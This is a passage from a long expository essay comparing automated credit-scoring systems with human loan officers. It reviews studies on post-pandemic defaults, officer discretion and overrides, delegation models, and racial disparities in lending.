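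The pandemic also began a few months after the bank's first change. If the government let small firms postpone their payments, their recorded defaults would fall even without better ratings. Chen and colleagues tried several checks. The estimated fall in defaults grew to 4.9 points when they left out retail, transport and hospitality, and stayed at about 2.7 points when they allowed for separate trends in each region and industry. Neither check would remove the effect of a national program that helped small firms in every industry.

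The best evidence against a relief program as the explanation comes from comparing regions. Defaults fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points more in regions where the bank had previously left many loans unrated, and a relief program would have no obvious reason to favor those regions. But those regions may have had more small firms, since small and medium-sized firms accounted for 89% of the unrated loans. It seems clear that the bank could rate more firms once it had more data, but much less clear how many defaults this prevented.

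Evidence from American banks supports the same conclusion. In *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025), Piao, Wang and Weng linked a confidential Census Bureau survey to data on banks' lending. The share of banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019. Banks that used it more lent significantly more to distant small businesses, about which they have less soft information. Their distant borrowers also defaulted less and paid lower interest rates.

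Better-run banks might both adopt AI and lend well at a distance, so Piao and colleagues used banks' proximity to AI vendors to isolate AI use unrelated to how well a bank was run. The effect remained, and they found no similar effect for cloud systems or other software. This makes it less likely that AI use was just a sign of a modern bank, although banks near AI vendors may differ in other ways.

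A bank that uses AI may still leave the lending decision to a person. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, surveyed banks in 2022 and announced in 2024 that new technology had not replaced staff-intensive lending to small businesses. Only 3% of banks fully automated small-business lending, and only for very small loans, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC survey* (2024). Piao and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that AI helps banks assess distant firms than that it can assess them alone.

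### What happened after COVID-19

Khoei asked whether automated underwriting still works well when conditions change suddenly. She couldn't just compare automated loans with manual ones, because lenders tend to automate the easy cases. But at the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, the share of automated loans jumped by 16 to 24 percentage points at certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. A borrower with a score of 721 is about as likely to repay as one with 719, but Nissan is more likely to handle her application automatically.

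Khoei compared defaults just above and just below these cut-offs, before and after the pandemic began. Crossing a cut-off changes how the lender handles only some of the applications, so she had to scale up the difference in defaults. Suppose the share of automated loans is 10 percentage points higher above a cut-off, and the default rate is half a point higher. If automation is the only reason for the difference in defaults, it raised defaults by 0.5 ÷ 0.10 = 5 points on the loans it affected.

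Her estimates, from about 180,000 loans, are below in percentage points. The approximate 95% margins follow from the statistics in her paper.

| Time since the loan | Average default rate | Automated minus manual, before COVID-19 | Change in that gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3% | 1.3 ± 5 | 3.6 ± 4 |
| 24 months | 1.4% | 0.5 ± 8 | 9.1 ± 8 |
| 36 months | 2.7% | 1.6 ± 13 | 14.3 ± 12 |

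Khoei reads the third column as showing that the two methods did equally well before the pandemic. This fits the car-loan trial, where the system had little advantage among borrowers with good credit. But the margins of error are several times larger than the default rates, so the true difference could be large in either direction.

The estimates for the pandemic are too large to describe a typical automated loan. Khoei's averages imply that more than a third of the loans these lenders made after the outbreak were automated. If automation had added 9.1 percentage points to the default rate on those loans, the overall default rate at 24 months would have been above 3%, but it was below 1.4%. The estimates apply only to borrowers whose treatment depended on which side of a cut-off they fell, but the direction of the effect is still more believable than its size.

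Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with lenders that use both methods, in a sample of 4.45 million loans. After the outbreak, default rates at the fully automated lenders rose relative to the others by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months, 1.9 at 24 and 2.6 at 36. The relative rise was largest among borrowers with low credit scores.

These figures are more plausible, but here too most of the change may have been in the comparison group, the mixed lenders. Before the pandemic, 0.4% of the fully automated lenders' loans defaulted within a year, against 2.5% of the mixed lenders' loans. Defaults then fell overall, and the fully automated lenders had little room to improve. The mixed lenders may have improved because their underwriters became more careful, as Khoei thinks, or because their borrowers, who were riskier, benefited more from pandemic relief. Khoei compared borrowers with similar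 credit scores and incomes, which addresses some of this concern but probably not all of it.

### Missing soft information or outdated data

Khoei argues that human underwriters adapted to the pandemic but automated systems did not. Near the cut-offs, the humans lent less relative to the car's value than the automated systems did. She thinks they knew which industries were about to lay people off and knew that relief programs had inflated credit scores. Her data record the loans but not the underwriters' reasoning, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

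Even if she is right, little of this knowledge was soft information about a particular borrower. Anyone could read in the news that hotels were laying people off. A lender could have added a rule that reduced loans to hotel workers without interviewing any of them.

If a borrower could pause her payments without hurting her credit record, a score of 720 in late 2020 was weaker evidence that she would repay than a 720 in 2019. The inflated scores were recorded correctly, but their meaning had come to depend on context, like that of the two loan officers' 3s for honesty. A model trained on older loans still weighted a 720 as if its meaning hadn't changed.

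The gap between automated and manual loans narrowed in the third year after the outbreak, presumably because lenders had retrained their models on new repayment records. This also suggests that the original training data were out of date, since retraining would not have narrowed the gap if the problem had been the models' inability to interview borrowers. Khoei's 2026 conference poster therefore calls the cause "model risk", meaning errors from training data that contain no comparable shock.

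Soft information may still have played some part. An underwriter who calls to ask whether an applicant's employer is about to close will learn more in a crisis than in a normal year, so soft information could matter during a pandemic and hardly at all before it. Khoei can't test this, because she doesn't know whom the underwriters called. The lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans after the outbreak, and the higher payments could have caused some of the extra defaults.

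Lenders can stop using a model they no longer trust. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz studied online lenders to small businesses in March 2020. According to Khoei's account, the lenders' models became unreliable as the economy deteriorated, and the lenders cut back or stopped lending while leaving the terms of their remaining loans essentially unchanged. When this happens, much of the harm from an outdated model falls on sound businesses that can't get a loan, which doesn't show up in the default rate.

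Lenders with human underwriters, unlike fully automated ones, could also move loans from automated to manual review, but they did so for only about 2.6% of their loans. Khoei attributes this to their underwriters already being busy and new ones taking a long time to train. Keeping some underwriters on is therefore a kind of insurance, and the expense will look like waste in any year that resembles the training data.

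### When more data can replace a visit

More hard data can make up for missing soft information if the relevant fact leaves a record, the record means much the same for every borrower, and the bank has seen how many similar borrowers turned out. The roadworks and the café chain meet these conditions fairly well. Both would show up in the baker's invoices, and a bank with thousands of other firms' invoices could learn what a four-month dip followed by a recovery usually means. The system must also be able to use such patterns, and a simple score may be unable to, as Liu's linear formula shows.

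The partner who left is harder to capture in data. A business register might show his departure, but it wouldn't show that the baker became vague when the officer asked about him. If the officer typed that into a database, a model could learn little from it without many similar notes and a record of what happened to those firms. More data also can't help much when conditions have just changed, because loans made under the new conditions haven't yet been repaid or defaulted. People have an advantage then if they can work out the effects of the change before anyone has measured them.

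All of these studies measure lending mainly by profit or default, so they can't show whether a lender loses anything else it cares about by automating. The car-loan trial counts the system's higher interest rates as a success, though borrowers paid more as a result.

None of the studies compares a system with an officer who visited the borrower and then made the decision himself. The underwriters in the car-loan trial and the officers in Liu's study all worked at a distance, from files. If Stein is right, they had less soft information to lose than the baker's officer did, and less reason to gather it.

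## What human discretion adds to a machine's recommendation

A lender can have a scoring system assess every application and still give a loan officer the final decision. The value of the officer's discretion is how much better or worse his decisions are than the system's recommendations. He changes nothing when he agrees with them, so that value depends entirely on the cases where he departs from them.

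Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and its system decides 900 of them correctly. If an officer overrides 40 of the system's recommendations and is right in 25 cases, he corrects 25 mistakes and adds 15, so the bank ends up with 910 correct decisions. If he overrides 150 and is right in 50 cases, he corrects twice as many mistakes but adds 100, so the bank ends up with only 850.

### Meehl's broken leg

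In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* that simple formulas usually predict behavior at least as well as experts do. Later studies mostly supported this. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies, no more than 5% of which favored the experts. But he also gave the standard example of when to ignore a formula.

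Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, and then you learn that he broke his leg this morning. It would be silly to stick with 90%. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it may not include any. Nobody could add a term for every such event, but a person who hears of one can see immediately that it changes the prediction.

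A broken leg is easy to confirm and nearly settles the question. A fire at the bakery last night would be comparable. The owner's vagueness about her partner is much weaker evidence, because the officer has to infer both that something is wrong and that it is serious enough to stop her repaying. Meehl warned that people think they have found a broken leg far too often. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and that their mistaken corrections outnumber their good ones.

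How sure the officer needs to be depends on which way he wants to overrule the system. Suppose the bank earns $6,000 if the baker repays and loses $30,000 if she defaults, and call the chance of default d. Lending is worthwhile if

(1 − d) × 6,000 > d × 30,000

which means d has to be below about 17%. To overturn a rejection, the officer must be at least 83% sure that she will repay. To overturn an approval, he only has to think that the chance of default is above 17%. A serious doubt can therefore justify refusing a loan, while a good impression usually isn't enough to justify making one.

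### A slider for trade creditors

For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomized experiment with 428 trade creditors. These are companies that ship goods and let their customers pay later, like the wholesalers who read Dun's reports. All of them subscribed to Credit2B, a firm that pools its members' payment records. Credit2B uses a neural network, trained to separate late payers from punctual ones, to score each customer from 0 to 100 and recommend a credit line.

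At the end of November 2018, Costello and colleagues gave about half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering each recommended credit line. The instructions told lenders to use it to apply their expertise and private information. Neither group knew about the experiment. The lenders without a slider could still depart from the recommendations to some extent, though some of them needed a senior manager's approval, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

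The lenders with sliders moved further from the recommendations without lending more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and shifted credit from the safest customers toward those with lower scores. Costello and colleagues report that over the next two months these lenders had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the other lenders, and their customers' average credit score, from a separate bureau, rose by 2 to 3 points more.

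The improvement came mainly from borrowers with little on record, which in this study meant private companies with no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies that had an account. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to use new kinds of data and no longer needed human help with most small firms. They may be right, but Credit2B keeps the network's inputs secret, and a company with a Facebook page probably also leaves more of the ordinary records that any credit model would use.

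Discretion increased risk among customers with more suppliers than the median, whose business other companies were presumably competing for. These customers paid later, and their credit scores fell by 1.2 points relative to the control group. Yet orders at the lenders with sliders grew by 68% more than at the others. Costello and colleagues suggest that people were weighing several goals and accepted more risk to win sales, while the network had been trained on only one goal.

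This is plausible for trade credit, which usually carries no interest. A supplier makes its money on the goods, so it may sensibly sell to a customer who often pays late. But the figure for orders covers each lender's whole business, so the study can't show that the contested customers placed the extra orders. Such a large increase is also hard to believe when total credit hadn't changed. The lenders may instead have competed too hard, as the underwriters in the car-loan trial seem to have done. Data on how the lenders rewarded their staff might have helped to tell these explanations apart, but Costello and colleagues had none.

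Costello and colleagues also didn't register their subgroups in advance, and if researchers try enough subgroups, some will show an effect by chance. They did choose the subgroups from existing theory, and an automated search picked out much the same borrowers. But that search selected the borrowers whose credit changed most, and those may not be the ones on whom discretion improved the results.

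### A lender that brought its officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in China's Zhejiang province that typically lends small businesses several hundred thousand yuan. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied invoices at a state-owned bank.) Loan officers made the company's lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system replaced them completely in 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought officers back to make the final decision on the system's recommendations.

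Regulators had capped the company's interest rates at 24%, which limited how far it could cover high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing it toward a wider range of small businesses, where it expected soft information to matter more. Chen and colleagues don't say that the system had been predicting badly. The new officers came with experience from other financial institutions, so the company depended on other lenders having continued to train people.

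The system uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns each application at random to an officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer makes the decision and must write down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The system had recommended rejecting 61% of these borrowers. The officers' average credit limit was 27% higher than the system's, and their average interest rate was 14.5% rather than 18%.

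To measure what the officers added, Chen and colleagues compared each loan's profit with an estimate of what it would have earned on the system's terms:

contribution = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the system's terms) ÷ amount lent

In a worked example from Chen and colleagues, the system recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company earned 5,933 yuan on the loan. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the system's limit, and estimate that 50,000 yuan at the system's rate would have earned 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is therefore the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the amount lent.

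The officer's loan earned more only because it was twice as large. It earned 5.9% of the amount lent, compared with 7.0% on the system's terms. If the company could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar borrower at the system's rate, it would have earned more by following the system.

By this measure the officers added 0.2% on average. They improved 57% of the loans and made 43% worse. The average is so close to zero that its sign depends on an assumption about the borrowers the system would have rejected. In a December 2025 version of the paper, the average was about −0.5%, with 52% of loans improved. It turned positive after Chen and colleagues replaced the system's suggested interest rate for these borrowers with the average rate on the previous month's loans, reasoning that the company would have lent the money to somebody else. Either choice is defensible, so the study does not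 show whether the officers helped on average.

The measure also seems to penalize caution. Suppose the system recommends 300,000 yuan, the officer approves 100,000, and the loan earns 8%. At the same interest rate, the calculation would credit the system with 24,000 yuan and the officer with 8,000, so the officer's contribution would be −16% of the amount lent. But the officer may have had good reason to think the borrower couldn't handle 300,000. This penalty probably explains why the worst 1% of contributions were below −23%, even though the company nearly always recovered its principal.

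### When the officers helped

Chen and colleagues were more interested in what separates good interventions from bad ones. They sorted the officers' written reasons by topic and compared loans approved in different circumstances. The table shows how much higher or lower the officer's contribution was in each circumstance, in percentage points of the amount lent. The last two columns split the year at July 1, when the company changed how it evaluated officers.

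| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's comments are long | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comments mention the firm's prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comments mention family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
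| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Employee handling the application is in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the system had processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Decision came at a peak hour | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
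| Decision came around a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The first five rows list signs of soft information, and the next three list signs of conflicts of interest or weak supervision. Chen and colleagues interpret the last four as signs of distrust of the system or mental fatigue. Officers did better when they had learned something about the borrower and worse when they had a reason to be lenient, as expected from Stein's theory and the evidence on loan officers' incentives.

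The earlier version of the paper also estimated that soft information accounted for about 9% of the explained variation in officers' contributions, conflicts of interest for 18% and cognitive limits for 33%. But the whole analysis, which also included the month, the industry and the individual officer, explained only about 3% of the total variation, so a bank that knew all of these things about a decision would still have little idea whether the officer had improved it.

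Nearly all of the share for cognitive limits came from whether the borrower had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues argue that the system is better at such complicated cases and that officers who depart from it anyway are showing distrust. But a borrower's other loans are weak evidence of an officer's distrust. Officers may instead have given smaller limits to people who were already in debt, which the measure counts as a loss whenever the borrower repays. In one check, Chen and colleagues assumed that people borrow the same amount whatever their limit, unless the limit is too low to allow it. The estimated effect of other loans shrank from 1.4 points to 0.6, and only two of the five signs of soft information remained statistically significant.

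### The applications that disappear

Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping information on rejected applicants, so the data contain only loans that an officer approved. Suppose the system recommends a loan, but the officer turns it down after learning in the meeting that the applicant's business partner has emptied the firm's account. He may have saved the company a lot of money, but the case won't appear in the data.

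Chen and colleagues reply that, according to the company, officers rarely reject an applicant the system has approved. They argue that when both reject the applicant, the officer has added nothing, so leaving the case out does no harm. Liu, who had earlier tried to isolate the soft information in loan officers' decisions, responded in a 2026 discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. He accepts the argument for officers' average contribution but not for the comparisons in the table. Officers may overturn a rejection mainly when they have heard something good about the applicant, and the signs of soft information in the data are nearly all favorable. He therefore thinks the estimated benefit of soft information is probably too high. The estimated harm from conflicts of interest may be too low, because the missing rejections probably come from stricter officers. The estimate for distrust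 of the system could be biased in either direction.

Liu proposes finding out how often officers reject applications that the system has approved. If they do so less than 5% of the time, he would worry little, but at 20% or 30% the comparisons would need much stronger caveats. The company might be able to supply these totals even though it can't keep the individual files.

Liu is most troubled by the assumption that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the system's. An officer does the most damage when he doubles a loan and the borrower then can't keep up with the payments. The borrower might have repaid the smaller loan, but the calculation treats it as a default too, which understates the harm the officer did. Chen and colleagues obtained similar results when they excluded all defaulted loans, but this also removes the cases Liu is worried about.

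Defaults also cost this company unusually little, because China has no personal bankruptcy and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame him into paying. A lender that loses half of a loan when the borrower defaults would need much better evidence before overturning a rejection. The profit figures leave out the harm this method of collection does to borrowers and their families.

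### Showing officers the machine's reasons

An officer can also improve on a recommendation without knowing anything extra about the borrower. *The Power of Disagreement*, by Tian Lu and his co-authors, tested this in a field experiment on loan evaluations. The experiment varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation, Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026). Seeing those factors made it easier to tell when questioning the AI was justified, though the university's article describes this as encouraging people to question it.

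Evaluators who saw the factors were better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm, though they didn't disagree much more often. They did best when they overrode it because its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Suppose a system recommends rejecting the baker because she is short of cash, but also lists her high bank balance in her favor. The officer might check and find that one figure comes from an account she closed last year.

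The algorithm was already very accurate, so most of the improvement came from a small number of corrections. Decisions got worse when people disagreed with it too often, as Meehl would have expected. The successful corrections mainly approved qualified borrowers whom the algorithm would have rejected, without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. Lu's interview gives no figures, so it is hard to say whether the improvement would cover the cost of the evaluators' time.

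In a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) found that evaluators made significantly better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. This suggests that explanations work best when people have plenty of information to check them against.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their decisions on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. People apparently find it easier to improve their decisions with information the machine lacks than with its predictions.

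### Which cases a person should decide

A loan application can be hard to judge because there is little on file, or because there is a lot on file and the facts interact. People seem to help when there is little on file, as they did with Credit2B's opaque borrowers. When the file is full but complicated, the evidence from the car-loan trial and Liu's decision trees favors the machine. So rather than send its officers every hard application, a bank should probably give a young firm with few records priority over an established one with six loans and a confusing balance sheet. It could also send them cases in which the system's stated reasons conflict.

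An officer who departs from a recommendation should be able to name something the system didn't have. If the system has the baker's invoices, it has already used last spring's drop in sales, and marking her down for the drop would count it twice. A signed order from the café chain and the news that her son will help with repayments are both new information.

The drawback of such a rule is that the officer can't always say what he has noticed. If the bank accepts only reasons he can document, he will look for documents, as Stein predicted, and the vague answer about the partner will stop counting. The bank could allow each officer a small number of overrides on judgment alone and record how they turn out. A limit would force him to save them for his strongest cases, which partly addresses Meehl's warning. To find out whether the officer's refusals are sound, the bank would also have to make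 a few of the loans he refused, chosen at random. Otherwise it will have the same gap in its data as the lender in Zhejiang.

Incentives affect whether officers use their discretion well. Before July 2024, the Zhejiang company didn't explicitly count loan quality when it evaluated officers, and a large screen in the meeting room showed them how many loans each colleague had approved that day. A new policy then gave equal weight to the number of loans and their default rate. Afterwards, information about family support added significantly more to profit, and the losses on borrowers from an officer's home province mostly disappeared. Ratings improved similarly at the Chinese state bank that made its officers responsible for them. But at the Zhejiang company, the penalties for lagging behind colleagues and for deciding at peak hours grew. All the officers switched to the new policy at once,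 and the company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the policy may not have caused all of these changes.

An officer also has to stay alert when the system is nearly always right. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions. He tested this with 181 recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés, and those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately. A bank that improves its scoring system may therefore need to give its officers fewer cases and more time for each.

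A person with the final say can be useful even without improving the recommendation. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that when a human banker had the final say on AI-generated investment advice, the advice was no worse and customers were more likely to follow it, especially when the decision was risky. Customers in the experiment ended up better off. But a person's involvement could presumably make people trust bad advice too, so a bank shouldn't keep an officer just to make its system more persuasive.

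The bank should reward the officer for what it wants him to add. If it pays him only for avoiding defaults, he has no reason to overturn a rejection, however strong his evidence that the borrower will repay. If it wants him to consider that the baker might stay a customer for twenty years, it has to evaluate him partly on whether customers stay.

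## Choosing between a biased person and a system that sees less

What the loan officer learned at the bakery helps the bank only if he uses it for the bank's purposes. The officers in Zhejiang and the underwriters in the car-loan trial seem not always to have done so, and it is a mistake to assume that people reliably upheld a bank's values before it used machines. We can use a short model to weigh what the officer knows against what he does with it.

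### When bias costs more than missing information

Suppose the right size for a loan, in thousands of dollars, is

right loan = h + s

Here h is the best estimate of the right loan size from everything on record, and s is the adjustment that soft information would justify. Only the officer sees s, which averages zero among borrowers with the same file. The loss from a decision is the squared difference between the actual loan size and the right one.

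The system lends h, so it misses by s each time. Its average loss is the variance of s, written σ².

The officer lends h + s + b + e. His bias, b, is the amount by which he routinely lends too much or too little, and e is a random error that averages zero and has variance v. He misses by b + e, and since the random errors cancel out on average, his average loss is b² + v. The bank should therefore choose him over the system if

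b² + v < σ²

Suppose he tends to lend $10,000 too much and his random errors have a standard deviation of $10,000. He might handle two kinds of borrower, with these invented figures:

| | Young bakery | Established wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of s | 20 | 8 |
| System's loss, σ² | 400 | 64 |
| Officer's loss, b² + v | 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Better choice | Officer | System |

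The officer is equally biased and careless in both cases, but the answer changes because a visit to the wholesaler would reveal little that isn't already in its audited accounts. If his bias doubled to $20,000, his loss would rise to 500, and the bank would do better to use the system for the bakery too.

Squared error is a crude measure for lending because it penalizes a loan that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount, although a default usually costs more than a missed sale. But the model does distinguish how much a person can see from how well their decisions serve someone else. People often confuse the two when they defend human judgment.

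A constant bias is also the easiest kind to fix. If the bank knows that an officer always lends $10,000 too much, it can cut his loans by $10,000, though this may stop working once he notices. A bias that varies between borrowers is harder to spot. If an officer lends $10,000 too much to people like himself and $10,000 too little to an equal number of others, his average bias is zero and the bank's totals look fine. But b² is still 100 on every loan.

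### Asking for a report instead

The bank could also ask the officer what he found and make the decision itself, hoping to use his knowledge without giving him control. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that this is often worse than letting him decide. The bank should delegate the decision as long as the conflict of interest between them is not too large relative to the bank's own uncertainty.

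To see why, suppose that s is equally likely to be anything from −30 to 30, that the officer observes it exactly, and that he wants every loan to be 6 larger than the bank does. If the bank believed his reports, he would add 6 to each. Expecting this, the bank would subtract 6, so he would add 12, and so on. The bank therefore can't believe any exact figure he reports.

A vague report can be truthful. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", and the bank lends h − 21 if he says "low" and h + 9 if he says "high". When s is −12, he wants a loan of h − 6, which is halfway between the two, so he doesn't care which he gets. When s is below −12 he prefers to say "low", and when it is above −12 he prefers to say "high". The bank's responses also make sense, because −21 and 9 are the midpoints of the two ranges. But the bank learns very little, because he tells it only which range s is in when he knows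 s exactly.

The average losses, worked out the same way for other levels of bias, are:

| Officer's bias | He decides | He reports and the bank decides | The system decides from the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 300 |
| 6 | 36 | 111 | 300 |
| 20 | 400 | 300 | 300 |

As the bias shrinks, the loss from letting him decide falls with the square of the bias, while the loss from vague reports falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to the bias. With a bias of 20, no report is believable, and the bank should rely on the file. In this example, asking for a report is not the best option at any level of bias.

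Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, and that she sometimes does best to give control to an intermediary. A limit set in advance works better than a veto. If the bank lets the officer choose any loan up to h + 24, his average loss falls from 36 to about 31. If the bank instead programmed the system to add his reported figure to h, he would enter whatever figure produced the loan he wanted, so he would in effect be making the decision.

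Dessein's result depends on the bank knowing the officer's bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that if the conflict of interest depends on something only the agent knows, reports can become more informative and the comparison can go either way. An officer who is fair to most applicants but favors his friends is an example.

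In a laboratory experiment, a manager had to pick one of three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favorite paid her 120 points and the worker 10, while the worker's favorite paid her 10 and the worker 120. The manager could keep the decision and hear from the worker first, or delegate it and limit which projects the worker could choose. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of shared interests is above 70%, two if it is between about 52% and 70%, and only one if it is lower.

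Managers who delegated set tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But many kept the decision and asked workers for reports, and the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on that choice. Asking worked better than the simplest version of the theory predicted, because workers nearly always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted their reports mainly when interests clashed. So a bank that can't delegate authority can still learn from reports, though it will learn least when interests clash, which is when it most needs the information.

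### Racial gaps in loans without credit risk

The best setting for measuring human bias would be one where soft information about repayment has no legitimate use. The Paycheck Protection Program, which the US government created in March 2020 to help small businesses through the pandemic, came close. Private lenders made the loans, each for 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll and on the same terms for everyone. The government guaranteed the full amount, so a lender had no financial reason to care whether the borrower was honest or baked good bread.

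*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) covers 4.2 million of these loans and predicts owners' race from their names and locations. Black-owned businesses received 3.3% of small banks' loans, 6.2% of those from the four largest banks and 26.5% of those from fintech lenders, online firms that had automated most of the process. Fintech lenders made 17.4% of all loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned businesses.

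Much of this had causes other than prejudice. Lenders earned a percentage of each loan, so a small loan was hardly worth an employee's time. Black-owned firms tended to need small loans and to be in places with few bank branches. They were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to have borrowed from a fintech lender, but adjusting for loan size, location, industry and other characteristics reduced the gap to 12.1 points.

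Some smaller banks automated partway through the program by handing their processing to a software provider. The share of their loans going to Black-owned businesses, initially 4.4%, rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that didn't automate. The rise was still 4.3 points after controlling for the kinds of firms the banks served. This is better evidence than the comparison between lenders because it follows the same banks over time.

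Howell and colleagues also had about 280,000 completed applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent them to lenders almost at random, with no input from applicants. At fintech lenders, race made no difference to the chance of getting a loan. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get one. Firms sent to conventional lenders were also more likely to end up with no loan from anyone. The effect of automation was larger in areas with more anti-Black prejudice, as measured by Google searches, tests of bias and housing segregation. These results are hard to explain without some discrimination by bank staff.

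However, the same program also provides evidence against automation. *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023) found that signs of misreporting, such as unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address and implausibly high pay per employee, were concentrated at certain fintech lenders. These lenders' suspicious lending in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the program. According to Texas McCombs' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, 12% of all loans had at least one such sign, compared with 23% of fintech loans.

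Howell and colleagues found no evidence that differences in fraud explained the racial gap, so both findings can be true. A process with few checks gives a lender little opportunity to discriminate and little chance of noticing a fake payroll. The banks had mostly automated paperwork. Because no lender stood to lose money, the program can't show whether an automated system predicts repayment fairly.

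### Which borrowers get the benefit of soft information

In ordinary lending, repayment matters, and bias is much harder to isolate. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) found that the same lender was 7.8 percentage points more likely to deny a Black mortgage applicant than a White one with similar finances. The characteristics the researchers could observe explained at most 41% of the gap in denials. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* had better data, including the recommendations of government underwriting software that doesn't consider race. Recorded risk explained most of the gap in that data. The remaining 1 to 2 percentage points were at least partly due to risk factors that the lenders could see but the researchers couldn't.

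The public data lack applicants' credit scores, which probably explains much of the difference. The smaller estimate is more believable and suggests human bias in recent mortgage decisions is modest. But software already does much of the work in mortgage lending, so the estimate is weak evidence about bias among loan officers with wide discretion.

An officer can also treat people unequally by paying attention to some and not to others. Muckley, Tao and Zhao (2026), in *Soft information imbalance is bad for fair credit allocation*, looked for this in US mortgage applications from 2018 to 2023. For each bank, county and year, they measured the share of the variation in decisions that recorded facts explained (R²) and attributed the rest (1 − R²) to soft information. For example, if recorded facts explained 70% of the variation for White applicants and 80% for minority applicants, officers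 would seem to be using more soft information about the White applicants.

That was the pattern in 73% of counties. Where the imbalance was larger, lenders denied minority applicants more often, and the minority borrowers they accepted were more likely to default. Interest rates did not differ, presumably because software largely sets them. If officers had simply held minority applicants to a harsher standard, those they approved should have defaulted less. The higher default rate suggests that officers knew too little about minority applicants to tell good risks from bad.

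The measure is weak because unexplained variation includes not only soft information (s) but also the officer's random errors (e) and any recorded fact missing from the researchers' data. To establish cause and effect, Muckley and colleagues used the share of cloudless weekdays in each county, reasoning that sunshine improves officers' moods and so changes how they interpret what they hear. But a mood is closer to a random error than to knowledge about a borrower. Liu tested whether the unexplained part of a loan decision predicted repayment, and the same test would help here.

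If they are right, the choice between officer and system could depend on who is applying. Suppose the officer in the earlier example learns s only for White bakers and relies on the file for everyone else, with his usual bias and carelessness. His average loss is 200 for White bakers and 400 + 200 = 600 for the others, while the system's is 400 for both groups. With equal numbers of each, the bank would see no difference in overall average loss, but half of its customers would be much better off with the system.

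### Systems that misjudge whole groups

The model assumes that s averages zero among borrowers with the same file. That can be true overall even if it isn't true for any group of those borrowers. Suppose that, among borrowers with the same file, women merit loans $5,000 larger than h and men merit loans $5,000 smaller. The average is zero, but the system is wrong about each sex in a predictable direction, just as a biased officer would be.

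*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compared profits on 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019 with no human involvement. A lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same return on every group, even if some groups default more. The platform earned 8.3% a year on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest, so its policy should have produced higher returns on loans to these groups.

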